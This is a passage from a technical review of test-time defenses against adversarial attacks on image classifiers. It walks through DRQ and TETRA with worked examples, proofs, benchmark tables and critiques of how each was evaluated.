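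Schwinn and colleagues concluded that DRQ has to explore every class, including the one the network already predicts, because they observed that an attacker could otherwise manipulate the result. Suppose DRQ skipped the search for "cat" because the input is already classified as a cat, and measured the stability of "cat" at the input instead. An attacker could move a cat picture close to the dog border without crossing it. The network would still label the picture correctly, but the quantification attack would easily push it across, and "cat" would get a low score. DRQ would measure "dog" at the best dog example in range, so "dog" could win even though the base classifier was right.

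### The settings for adversarially trained networks

DRQ skips calibration for adversarially trained networks because their training radius ε is a good guide to how far a confident prediction extends. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average distance needed to cause an error was about twice ε, so DRQ sets R = 2ε for all adversarially trained networks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, R is 16/255 under ℓ∞ or 1 under ℓ2. For ImageNet, it is 8/255 under ℓ∞.

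With α = 0.5, the quantification radius is then ε, the size of change that the network was trained to resist. The attacked image lies within ε of the original, so the original and everything within ε of it fall inside the exploration radius. In principle, DRQ can therefore reach the original image and test the true class there.

Finding the original would not guarantee a correct answer, though. In the invented five-class example, the attack reduced the probability of "cat" to 0.36. The attacked image is within ε of the original, so a quantification attack that starts at the original can reach it, and the score of "cat" measured from there can be at most 0.36. DRQ can still choose "cat" if "dog" scores lower, or if exploration finds a point deeper inside the cat region.

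### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image is a single number and there are two classes, A and B. The input is 0. The network's confidence in A is 0.9 everywhere except within 0.2 of the input, where it falls to 0.2. Confidence in B is therefore 0.8 in this pocket and 0.1 outside it. The radius R is 1, and α is 0.5.

Standard inference looks only at the input and outputs B, with a confidence of 0.8. DRQ goes through these steps:

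1. Exploration towards A finds a point with confidence 0.9, for example 0.8.
2. Exploration towards B stays at 0, where confidence in B is 0.8.
3. Quantification for A searches from 0.3 to 1.3. This range misses the pocket, so A scores 0.9.
4. Quantification for B searches from −0.5 to 0.5. It leaves the pocket, so B scores 0.1.

DRQ outputs A whichever of the equally good A points exploration finds. If exploration stopped at 0.3, quantification would run into the pocket and A would score 0.2, which is still more than 0.1.

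The example also shows why α should be neither too small nor too large. The table covers the same two starting points with different values of α.

| α | Score of A | Score of B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With α = 0, DRQ compares only the highest confidence that each class can reach, so even a tiny pocket scores well. With α = 1, the quantification attack can always return to the input, so the pocket lowers A's score too.

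If the pocket were wider, extending 0.6 to each side of the input, quantification from 0 would never leave it, B would keep its score of 0.8, and DRQ would output B. An attacker who knows about DRQ therefore needs to find a wide region of the wrong class, not just a single misclassified point.

An ordinary border between two classes behaves differently from a pocket. Let u(x) be the probability of B, and suppose it rises steadily from left to right. The best example of A is then at x − R, and its weakest neighbour is at x − (1 − α)R. For B, the weakest neighbour is at x + (1 − α)R. Writing h for (1 − α)R, DRQ outputs B when

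u(x + h) + u(x − h) > 1

whereas the base classifier outputs B when u(x) is above 0.5. If confidence rises equally fast on both sides of the border, the two rules agree and DRQ changes nothing. If the network is more confident at distance h on the A side than at distance h on the B side, the border moves in favour of A. In the earlier example of a cat border that should be at 5 but is at 4, DRQ would help only if the network were surer of its cats than of its dogs at the same distance from the border.

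### What the smoothing result proves

Schwinn and colleagues also analysed DRQ mathematically for two classes. They let u(x) be the probability of class 1, so the classifier outputs class 0 when u(x) is below 0.5. They proved that both classes' scores never rise as α grows. At α = 0, each score is at least as high as the class's original probability, because exploration can only improve on the input. At α = 1, each score is no higher than that probability, because quantification can return to the input. They chose α = 0.5 as the natural compromise, and preliminary experiments supported this choice.

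The main result concerns a pocket of class 0. It assumes that x is the lowest point of u within a distance of 2R, and that u is strongly convex there, meaning that for some μ > 0 and any two points in that range,

u(x̂) ≥ u(x̃) + ⟨∇u(x̃), x̂ − x̃⟩ + μ‖x̂ − x̃‖²

In other words, u forms a bowl around x that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The proof follows the two searches:

- Exploration towards class 0 stays at x, the bottom of the bowl. Quantification then climbs the side as far as αR allows, and u rises by at least μα²R².
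- Exploration towards class 1 climbs to a distance of R. Quantification can come back by at most αR, so it ends at least (1 − α)R from the bottom, where u is higher than at x by at least μ(1 − α)²R².

DRQ uses one of these two values as its new probability of class 1, so the probability must rise by at least the smaller amount. The smaller amount is largest when α = 0.5, which gives

u_DRQ(x) ≥ u(x) + μR²/4

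DRQ therefore makes the bowl shallower, which Schwinn and colleagues call smoothing. They illustrate it with a classifier trained on two clouds of points. The classifier had learned a small island of one class inside the other class's region, and DRQ removed it.

The guaranteed increase is small, however. A probability cannot exceed 1, and at a distance of 2R the bowl must have risen by 4μR². So μR² is at most (1 − u(x))/4, and the guaranteed increase is at most (1 − u(x))/16, which is never more than about 0.06. This is enough to change the label only if u(x) was at least 7/15, or about 0.47. Real changes can be much larger, as in the one-dimensional example, which isn't convex.

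The theorem also doesn't depend on which class is correct. If the correct class occupied a small bowl-shaped region, DRQ would smooth it away too. The theorem also assumes strong convexity, which rules out flat areas and smaller dips within the bowl. That is a strong assumption for a deep network. The proof suggests the choice of α is sensible, but only experiments can show whether DRQ helps on images.

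### Accuracy under attack

The tests used four attacks from AutoAttack and two adaptive attacks. The table gives the worst-case accuracy over all six. The two DRQ columns differ in the norm that DRQ uses for its own searches.

| Classifier | Base classifier | DRQ with ℓ∞ | DRQ with ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast ℓ∞ adversarial training | 43.37% | 48.52% | 43.39% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger ℓ∞ network | 61.51% | 64.41% | 62.94% |
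| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 adversarial training | 66.77% | 75.16% | 72.65% |
| CIFAR-10, heavy data augmentation, no adversarial training | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 19.01% | 24.19% | 17.79% |

With ℓ∞ searches, DRQ improved all four adversarially trained classifiers, by 2.90 to 8.39 points. The paper's text reports an improvement of "up to 5.15%", but that is the first classifier's gain, and the gains for the ℓ2 classifier (8.39 points) and the CIFAR-100 classifier (5.18 points) are larger. The first classifier's gain may slightly overstate DRQ's benefit, because the team chose DRQ's settings in preliminary experiments on that classifier.

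The ℓ2 version did worse than the ℓ∞ version on every adversarially trained classifier, even the one trained under ℓ2, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. This may be because it searches a much smaller region. On a CIFAR image, an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about 3.5, while the ℓ2 version allows a length of at most 1.

The stronger ℓ∞ network is very likely the one used in the main Hedge Defense test, since both have a clean accuracy of 89.48%. Hedge Defense appeared to gain 2.5 points on that network, close to DRQ's 2.9, but the gain disappeared when Croce and colleagues attacked the full method. This doesn't prove that DRQ's gain would disappear too, but it shows that a better attack can remove a gain of about this size.

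DRQ did not improve the network without adversarial training, although it recovered the correct class on 84.49% of the images from one of the weaker attacks. On networks with neither adversarial training nor special augmentation, it made no considerable difference to robustness or clean accuracy. The calibrated radii for these networks were orders of magnitude smaller than those for the adversarially trained ones. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that a network must already be somewhat robust before DRQ can improve it.

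DRQ reduced clean accuracy only slightly. With ℓ∞ searches, accuracy fell from 89.48% to 89.22% on the stronger network and from 88.67% to 88.63% on the ℓ2 network. The fast-trained network started at 83.34%, and the paper gives two different figures for its accuracy with DRQ, 82.44% and 81.16%, so the loss was either 0.9 or 2.2 points. ImageNet accuracy did not change, although DRQ considered only the ten highest-ranked classes there. The team did not use this shortcut under attack because an attacker could push the true class out of the top ten. Searching all thousand classes would have taken too long, so they left ImageNet out of the attack tests.

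### Rotated and corrupted images

DRQ also helped on unattacked images. On images rotated by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, it raised the fast-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 43.74% to 61.31%. Across the five adversarially trained networks in this test, the ℓ∞ version gained between 7 and 18 points. Gains were much smaller on shifted images (at most 2.3 points) and on images with heavy noise, blur or simulated bad weather (0.4 to 2.0 points for the better version of DRQ). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, DRQ alone raised accuracy from 66.41% to 68.44%, and combining it with a separately trained denoising network raised accuracy to 70.74%.

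A weak attack cannot explain the rotation results, because a random rotation is not chosen to reach the nearest border and stop there. The results are therefore good evidence that the stability of each class carries information that a single forward pass does not use.

However, they don't show that this information remains available under attack. With ℓ2 searches, the heavily augmented network's accuracy on rotated images rose from 74.93% to 87.66%, but its worst-case accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

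### Attacks designed for DRQ

Both adaptive attacks search for images that stay misclassified when changed slightly, since such images are likely to lie in wide regions of the wrong class. They combine 100 steps of PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, PGD-noise makes ten noisy copies of the current image and averages their gradients. PGD-attack replaces the random noise with changes from four PGD attacks of seven steps each.

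The two adaptive attacks continue after the base classifier makes an error, so they avoid the main weakness of transferred AutoAttack images, many of which lie just past the decision boundary. They were more successful against DRQ than any of the AutoAttack components, for every classifier. Without them, DRQ's reported gains would have been considerably larger.

Still, both attacks take their gradients from the base classifier and never compute DRQ's scores. DRQ's choice depends on the gap between the scores of the wrong and the true class, and it may measure the true class's score at a point as far as 2ε from the attacked image. An attack that makes the classifier label images close to the attacked one "dog" cannot directly lower the score of the true class, "cat", at that more distant point.

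An end-to-end attack could do this, and Schwinn and colleagues tried one on the fast-trained network, including all of DRQ's searches in the gradient calculation. The sign function in PGD's steps blocks this calculation, so they replaced the sign with the gradient itself. The replacement did not affect DRQ's performance. With the same number of steps, the end-to-end attack's success rate was only 0.11 points higher than their adaptive attack's, and with the same amount of computation it was considerably less effective.

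The team traced the problem to gradients that vanished or exploded. An end-to-end gradient has to pass backwards through every step of exploration and quantification, and each step multiplies it by another factor. Over 40 steps, a gradient that shrinks by a fifth each time falls to about 0.0001 of its original size, and one that grows by a fifth each time increases almost 1,500-fold. Such a gradient is little help in deciding how to change the image, so the attack's weak result is poor evidence that DRQ can resist a good end-to-end attack. The gradient-free Square Attack was no more effective against the full method, but it is generally a weaker attack.

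Croce and colleagues attacked Hedge Defense by combining BPDA with a shortened defensive search, and the same combination might work on DRQ. An attacker could treat the changes found by DRQ's searches as fixed, compute the gradient of the two scores at the final points, and repeat the searches after each step. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on DRQ.

The paper includes several checks for hidden gradients. Worst-case accuracy on the fast-trained network fell to zero when the attack radius reached 32/255. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered DRQ's accuracy from 48.52% to 48.01%, and quadrupling it lowered it to 47.93%. An attack that tried 1,000 random changes per image had very little effect. These results suggest that the attacks ran properly. However, the main attacks used the base classifier's gradients, which were never in much doubt, and the checks leave open whether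 the base classifier was the right target.

### Replacing the searches with random noise

To test whether DRQ needs its compute-heavy searches, the team replaced one or both with random noise. Random quantification, for example, adds 20 different noise patterns to an image and keeps the lowest confidence. The table shows the change in robust accuracy relative to the base classifier, for the fast-trained CIFAR-10 network.

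| | Random exploration | Optimised exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Random quantification | −0.75 | −0.27 |
| Optimised quantification | −0.35 | +5.85 |

Neither search is useful without the other, which fits the one-dimensional example. Random noise rarely finds the direction in which a class is weakest, so random quantification is a little like setting α close to 0, and DRQ compares peaks. With random exploration, DRQ measures every class close to the input, in a place the attacker has chosen. The same was true on corrupted images, where full DRQ gained 2.03 points and all three reduced versions lost between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

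The paper labels +5.85 a worst-case gain, but the main worst-case gain for this network is 5.15. DRQ's gain against PGD-noise alone is also 5.85, so the ablation may have used only that attack. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Replacing ordinary PGD with PGD-noise in DRQ's exploration search raised worst-case accuracy from 48.52% to 49.56% and clean accuracy from 82.44% to 83.01%. This makes sense because PGD-noise favours points in broad regions, whereas ordinary PGD may settle on a high but narrow peak, which quantification then scores lower. In their conference slides, Schwinn and colleagues asked "Can it stand the test of time?" and then listed stronger inner attacks as the next step.

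### A later test by a rival team

Only one other team appears to have tested DRQ since. In 2023, Blau, Ganz and colleagues compared it with their own method, TETRA, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, using DRQ's official code and published settings. The table gives their results for DRQ on seen threats.

| Classifier and threat model | Clean accuracy, base → DRQ | Robust accuracy, base → DRQ |
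|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ℓ2 0.5 | 90.83% → 88.79% | 69.24% → 77.56% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% → 90.99% | 78.80% → 84.12% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.33% → 87.17% | 60.77% → 66.23% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 91.09% → 90.77% | 65.88% → 71.00% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 62.40% → 61.32% | 32.06% → 38.22% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 69.15% → 69.12% | 36.90% → 43.96% |

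DRQ raised accuracy by 5.1 to 8.3 points, and by more on many unseen threats. The largest gain was for the ResNet-50, which had been trained under ℓ2. Its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with radius 8/255 rose from 29.04% to 45.37%. These figures come from a rival team with no reason to favor DRQ, so they are good evidence that the code works and that the effect extends to other networks.

However, this was an easier test of robustness than the original one. Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the base classifier and gave the resulting images to DRQ, without using either of the adaptive attacks. SODEF gained 7 points in the same kind of test, but fell below its base classifier when Croce and colleagues transferred stronger adversarial images.

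In the same paper, DRQ reduced an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 95.26% to 10.95%, close to random guessing among ten classes. This conflicts with the original paper, in which Schwinn and colleagues found almost no effect on such networks. DRQ's calibration probably explains the difference. If Blau and colleagues kept the large fixed radius meant for adversarially trained networks, exploration could make an ordinary network confident in any class, and quantification could then destroy that confidence every time, leaving ten scores that carry no information about the picture.

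*Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues, 2025), the same team's follow-up, reprints the DRQ accuracies, so it does not count as a second test. It attacks only the base classifier, on the grounds that attacking the full methods is "computationally impossible". The end-to-end attempt on DRQ shows that such attacks are possible, although slow and hard to do well.

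Blau and colleagues also criticise DRQ for searching only a small neighbourhood of the image, which prevents it from making large changes to what the image shows. Their method removes that limit and compares how much the image has to change to become an example of each class.

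## TETRA, 2023: classifying by the distance to each class

TETRA estimates how much an image must change to become a convincing example of each class, and outputs the class that needs the smallest change. An attacked picture of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, so turning it into a convincing cat should take a smaller change than turning it into a convincing dog. Blau and colleagues presented TETRA at an ICML 2023 workshop and published essentially the same algorithm in 2025 under the name CODIP.

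TETRA uses the classifier's own gradients to change an image into another class, which is normally done with a generative model, a network trained to produce images. This can only work if following those gradients adds features that really belong to the class.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed the gradients as a picture, only scaling and clipping the values. The picture looked like noise for ordinarily trained networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

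The difference is easier to see after many gradient steps. Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with a much larger radius than in training. This produced a noisy version of the original picture on an ordinary network, but on an adversarially trained network the result often looked like an example of a different class. Blending that result with the original gave a plausible transition between the two classes.

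Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, use a similar test to decide whether a network has perceptually aligned gradients (PAG). They run a targeted attack with a large radius and check by eye whether the resulting image shows features of the target class, because they know of no numerical measure. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers also use the term for the simpler observation that a single gradient highlights the relevant parts of an image. TETRA needs the stronger property because it follows the gradients for many steps.

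### Why adversarial training aligns the gradients

Tsipras and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, so the features it still uses are closer to those people use. They illustrate the two kinds of feature with an artificial task with classes +1 and −1. One input number equals the class 95% of the time. Each of the others is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average that leans very slightly towards the class.

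Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak numbers and each leans toward the right class by 0.04. One alone is almost useless, but their average gives the right class more than 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training relies on them. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.08 reverses the lean and makes the average wrong more than 99.9% of the time, while the strong number hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for one type of linear classifier, training against the attack produces a classifier that keeps its 95% accuracy for any radius below 1.

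The gradients of these two classifiers differ in the same way as the pictures. The ordinary classifier's gradient is spread over thousands of numbers that look like noise, while the robust classifier's is concentrated on the one reliable number.

Srinivas and colleagues explain alignment geometrically. Realistic images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, which researchers call the image manifold. For a small random change u, a network's output f changes by approximately

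f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · u

If the network barely reacts to changes that lead off the manifold, its gradient must lie mostly along the manifold, where changes produce other realistic images. Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network must remain sensitive to some changes along the manifold to distinguish the classes. In experiments, robust networks reacted less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. The networks where this difference was largest also tended to have the best-aligned gradients, which the team measured by their similarity to the gradients of a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

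Classifiers can also have such gradients without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the image.

Ganz and colleagues tested the reverse connection, whether aligned gradients make a network robust. They trained networks on unaltered images only, with an extra loss that rewarded gradients pointing in a suitable direction, and got the best results with directions taken from a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 55.39% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 0% after ordinary training and 60.82% after adversarial training. Its clean accuracy fell from 93.61% to 78.56%. Aligned gradients therefore seem to produce robustness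 as well as result from it.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a method related to adversarial training favours sparse gradients in two-layer networks, but the proof does not cover adversarial training in its original form.

Aligned gradients also do not mean that a network classifies images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 of the top-ranked robust ImageNet classifiers with human judgements of 1,008 images. The classifiers agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of the judgements, while variation among people limited the possible agreement to about 86% to 88%. More robust classifiers did not agree with people more often. The change that makes a classifier assign an image to a class is therefore only a rough guide to the change that a person would need.

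### The algorithm

For each class i, TETRA looks for a change δ to the image x that minimises

L(f(x + δ), i) + (γ/2) ‖δ‖₂²

L is again cross-entropy. The second term penalizes the squared ℓ2 length of the change, with weight γ. Without this penalty, the search could turn an image of a cat into one of an entirely different cat, and the distance to the true class would mean little.

The search goes through these steps for every class:

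1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective, g = ∇L(f(x + δ), i) + γδ.
3. Replace δ with δ − α · g/‖g‖₂, where α is the step size, and clip any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 30 steps, then record the distance dᵢ = ‖δ‖₂.

TETRA outputs the class with the smallest dᵢ. On CIFAR-10 this takes 300 gradient steps per image. For datasets with more classes, a faster version called FETRA searches only the classes that the base classifier ranks highest.

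Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step equally long. Blau and colleagues consider this essential because the raw gradient may be so small that the search would hardly move.

Their 2025 supplement gives example distances for unaltered ImageNet pictures. A picture of a salt shaker moved 0.46 towards its true class, 3.60 towards "vase" and 11.78 towards "spoonbill", a wading bird. A picture of a damselfly moved 0.08 towards its true class, 3.03 towards "dragonfly" and 13.78 towards "mixing bowl". In these hand-picked examples, each picture moved least towards its true class, which is the pattern TETRA relies on.

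TETRA and DRQ both run a targeted search for every class, but they use the results differently. DRQ keeps each search within a fixed radius, attacks the image it finds and compares how much confidence is left. TETRA has no fixed radius or second attack and compares only the lengths of the changes. DRQ drops any class it cannot reach, but TETRA doesn't check whether the network assigns the changed image to the intended class. If a search for a wrong class gets stuck close to the original image, TETRA may choose that class because the failed search made only a small change.

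### When the shortest change corrects an error

TETRA corrects an error only if the change it finds for the true class is shorter than the change it finds for the class the network currently predicts. As an invented example, take a network with two classes, "cat" and "dog", and let s be its score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose an attack on an image of a cat has lowered s to −0.2, so that the probability is now 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat".

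If s changes equally fast in both directions, "dog" always needs the shorter change because it starts ahead, and TETRA repeats the base classifier's mistake. Suppose instead that s rises by 4 for every unit of distance towards "cat" but falls by only 1 for every unit towards "dog". The result then depends on the penalty:

| Penalty weight γ | Change towards "cat" | Change towards "dog" | TETRA's output |
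|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.52 | Cat |
| 300 | 0.007 | 0.0015 | Dog |

With the weak penalty, each search continues until the network assigns the class a fairly high probability, which requires a shorter change for "cat". With the strong penalty, each search stops almost immediately, and the length of the change depends only on the gradient at the starting point. That gradient is steeper for "cat", so the change for "cat" is longer.

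Perceptually aligned gradients are a reason to expect this asymmetry. Moving towards "cat" mostly undoes the attack, whereas moving towards "dog" convincingly means adding visible dog features that the picture lacks. Experiments are needed to determine how often the asymmetry occurs on real attacked images and is large enough to overcome the wrong class's lead.

The example also makes the published values of γ puzzling. On CIFAR-10, Blau and colleagues set γ between 200 and 400. At the minimum, the objective cannot be higher than it was at δ = 0, which gives

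(γ/2) ‖δ‖₂² ≤ −ln fᵢ(x)

With γ = 300, even a class with a probability of one in a million would have its minimum within about 0.3 of the image, a distance that ten steps of length 0.1 could easily cover. Yet in the TETRA paper, cutting the search from 30 such steps to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 84.86% to 70.28%, which suggests that many of the changes are longer than 1. The ImageNet distances are even harder to explain, because the paper's penalty weights for that dataset are 3,000 or more. The code may average the squared changes over all colour values instead of adding them up. On CIFAR-10, that would make the penalty 3,072 times weaker and put it in the range where the method could work.

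### Steps of a fixed length

The distances in the two-class example assume that each search reaches its minimum. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as it approaches a minimum because the gradient shrinks. TETRA's steps always have length α, so the search can jump back and forth over the minimum until it runs out of steps.

Suppose the search moves along a straight line, and the best change is 0.63 for "cat" and 0.88 for "dog". After 30 steps, TETRA would measure these distances:

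| Step size α | Distance to "cat" | Distance to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the smallest step size, both searches run out of steps before they reach the minimum. With the largest, both end up jumping between 0.5 and 1.0. Only the middle step size separates the two classes, so the measured distance depends on the step size as well as on the image. On a real image the path can bend, which makes exact ties unlikely, but the searches can still run out of steps or jump back and forth.

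In *Supplementary Material for Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a WideResNet-28-10 trained under ℓ∞ with radius 8/255. All four columns use 30 steps and γ = 300.

| Attack | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 82.96% | 84.86% | 82.14% | 73.78% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 (seen) | 65.40% | 66.96% | 67.85% | 63.78% |
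| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 33.29% | 35.15% | 39.11% | 32.39% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 74.14% | 74.84% | 73.32% | 68.52% |
| ℓ2 1.0 | 52.74% | 53.32% | 52.25% | 47.10% |

With α = 0.05, 30 steps cover a distance of at most 1.5, which seems slightly too short. Raising the number of steps to 100 brought clean accuracy back to 84.86%, the same as with α = 0.1. Going from 30 to 100 steps at α = 0.1 changed no figure by more than 0.05 points. So the results are stable when the steps are small and there are enough of them. With larger steps, the step size itself affects the predicted class. This is not always harmful, since α = 0.5 gave the best accuracy against both ℓ∞ attacks.

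### Tuning for each classifier

Blau and colleagues chose α and γ separately for each base classifier, then used the same values for clean images and all attacks.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Training threat | Step size α | Penalty weight γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 0.5 | 1.5 | 200 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.1 | 300 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.3 | 300 |

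The step size for the ResNet-50 is 15 times as large as for the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-28-10. A step size of 1.0 already reduced that WideResNet's performance considerably, so a user cannot assume that settings for one classifier will suit another.

The TETRA paper does not name a separate set of images for tuning, and its main CIFAR-10 results cover all 10,000 test images. If the team tuned on the same images, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high. This probably can't account for the whole gain, because all four step sizes in the supplement raised the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-28-10's accuracy on the seen threat above the 60.77% it had without TETRA.

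The comparison with DRQ depends more on tuning. The team ran DRQ with its published settings, and it reached 66.23% on the same test. TETRA did better with two of the four step sizes and worse with the other two.

### Results on CIFAR-10

All the attacked images in these results came from running AutoAttack on the base classifier, so none of the attacks were designed for TETRA or DRQ. Blau and colleagues cite the DRQ paper as a precedent for this procedure, but in that paper Schwinn and colleagues also used attacks designed for DRQ.

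On seen threats, TETRA was the most accurate for all four classifiers:

| Classifier and seen threat | Base classifier | DRQ | TETRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 0.5 | 69.24% | 77.56% | 78.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 78.80% | 84.12% | 85.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 60.77% | 66.23% | 66.86% |
| WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 65.88% | 71.00% | 72.02% |

TETRA gains 6.1 to 9.4 points over the base classifier, but DRQ achieves most of that gain too. TETRA's lead over DRQ is 0.6 to 1.4 points, small enough for the tuning to affect the comparison.

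In the ResNet-50 test, AutoAttack caused errors on only about 22% of the images, so most of them were probably unaltered, as in the SODEF test.

The differences are larger on unseen threats:

| Classifier and training threat | Unseen threat | Base classifier | DRQ | TETRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | 36.21% | 51.28% | 59.82% |
| | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.04% | 45.37% | 51.66% |
| | ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.93% | 7.09% | 14.96% |
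| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | 54.73% | 64.69% | 66.15% |
| | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 47.85% | 58.66% | 59.99% |
| | ℓ∞ 16/255 | 5.00% | 13.69% | 11.45% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 | 25.44% | 33.62% | 34.88% |
| | ℓ2 0.5 | 66.72% | 72.24% | 74.24% |
| | ℓ2 1.0 | 35.01% | 44.56% | 53.02% |
| WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 | 25.95% | 35.89% | 40.30% |
| | ℓ2 0.5 | 66.43% | 72.87% | 75.90% |
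| | ℓ2 1.0 | 27.21% | 39.51% | 49.21% |

TETRA's largest gain was 23.6 points, for the ResNet-50 against the ℓ2 attack with radius 1.0. It also beat DRQ by more than 8 points against this attack on three of the four classifiers. DRQ may have done worse because its radius is fixed, which Schwinn and colleagues based on the size of the changes used to train the network. But TETRA led by only 1.5 points on the ℓ2-trained WideResNet, so the fixed radius can't be the whole explanation.

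DRQ did better in one of these comparisons, by 2.2 points, on the ℓ2-trained WideResNet under ℓ∞ with radius 16/255. It also had higher clean accuracy on all four classifiers, and on one CIFAR-100 classifier it was slightly more accurate than unfiltered TETRA against the seen threat.

Blau and colleagues also report up to 52 points more accuracy than PAT, a form of adversarial training intended to protect against unseen threats. Most of that difference comes from the classifier to which they applied TETRA, an ℓ2-trained WideResNet. Under an ℓ2 attack, PAT scores 33.30%, while the WideResNet scores 78.80% without TETRA and 85.56% with it.

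### Other ways to measure the change

In place of ℓ2 length, Blau and colleagues also tried two other measures of the difference between the original and changed images: the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate how different two images look to people. The table compares ℓ2 with LPIPS.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, ℓ2 / LPIPS | Seen threat, ℓ2 / LPIPS | ℓ2 attack with radius 1.0, ℓ2 / LPIPS |
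|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 0.5 | 85.76% / 85.91% | 78.74% / 78.70% | 61.87% / 61.68% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 88.33% / 87.31% | 85.57% / 85.30% | 66.01% / 67.03% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.86% / 80.97% | 66.96% / 66.49% | 53.32% / 59.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.58% / 83.41% | 72.00% / 71.51% | 49.22% / 58.60% |

The team chose ℓ2 over LPIPS. ℓ2 was at least as good on every seen threat, though never by more than half a point, and it was usually better on clean images. But at the larger ℓ2 radius, LPIPS was better on three of the four classifiers, by as much as 9.4 points.

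These differences may come mostly from the settings rather than the distance measures. According to the 2025 supplement, the LPIPS test on the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-28-10 used α = 1.5 and γ = 400, while the ℓ2 test used α = 0.1 and γ = 300. Lowering γ to 100 with the ℓ2 distance gave 81.33% clean accuracy and 57.05% at the larger radius, which closed most of the gap to the LPIPS result. The ResNet-50's ℓ2 figures also differ from its main results by up to 2.9 points, probably because the settings changed there too.

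The results for ℓ1 are suspiciously close to those for LPIPS. Of the 20 accuracies reported for each, 17 are identical to two decimal places, and the other three differ by less than 0.2 points. ℓ1 sums pixel changes, while LPIPS uses a network to estimate visual similarity, so their results should differ more than that. The team may have computed the same distance twice by mistake. A fair comparison would keep the changed images fixed and vary only the distance measure.

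## Top-k filtering: letting the robust model shortlist the classes

TETRA takes 30 gradient steps per class, or 3,000 steps per image on CIFAR-100 and 30,000 on ImageNet. Blau and colleagues found that running it on ImageNet took too much time and memory to be feasible, so they let the base classifier discard most of the classes first. They called this faster version FETRA in 2023 and CODIP Top-k in 2025.

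FETRA first runs one ordinary forward pass to get a probability for each class. It keeps the k most probable classes, runs TETRA's search for each of them, and outputs the class that needs the smallest change to the image. Blau and colleagues used k = 10 on CIFAR-100 and k = 20 on ImageNet, where the shortlist reduces the number of gradient steps from 30,000 to 600.

The filter does not change the search for each class, so with the same step size and penalty, the distance to "cat" is the same whether the method also tests 9 other classes or 999. FETRA and TETRA can therefore disagree only when TETRA would have chosen a class outside the shortlist. In those cases, the filter corrects a mistake if the true class is on the shortlist and has the shortest distance of the classes there, and causes a mistake if TETRA's choice was the true class.

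### The limit set by top-k accuracy

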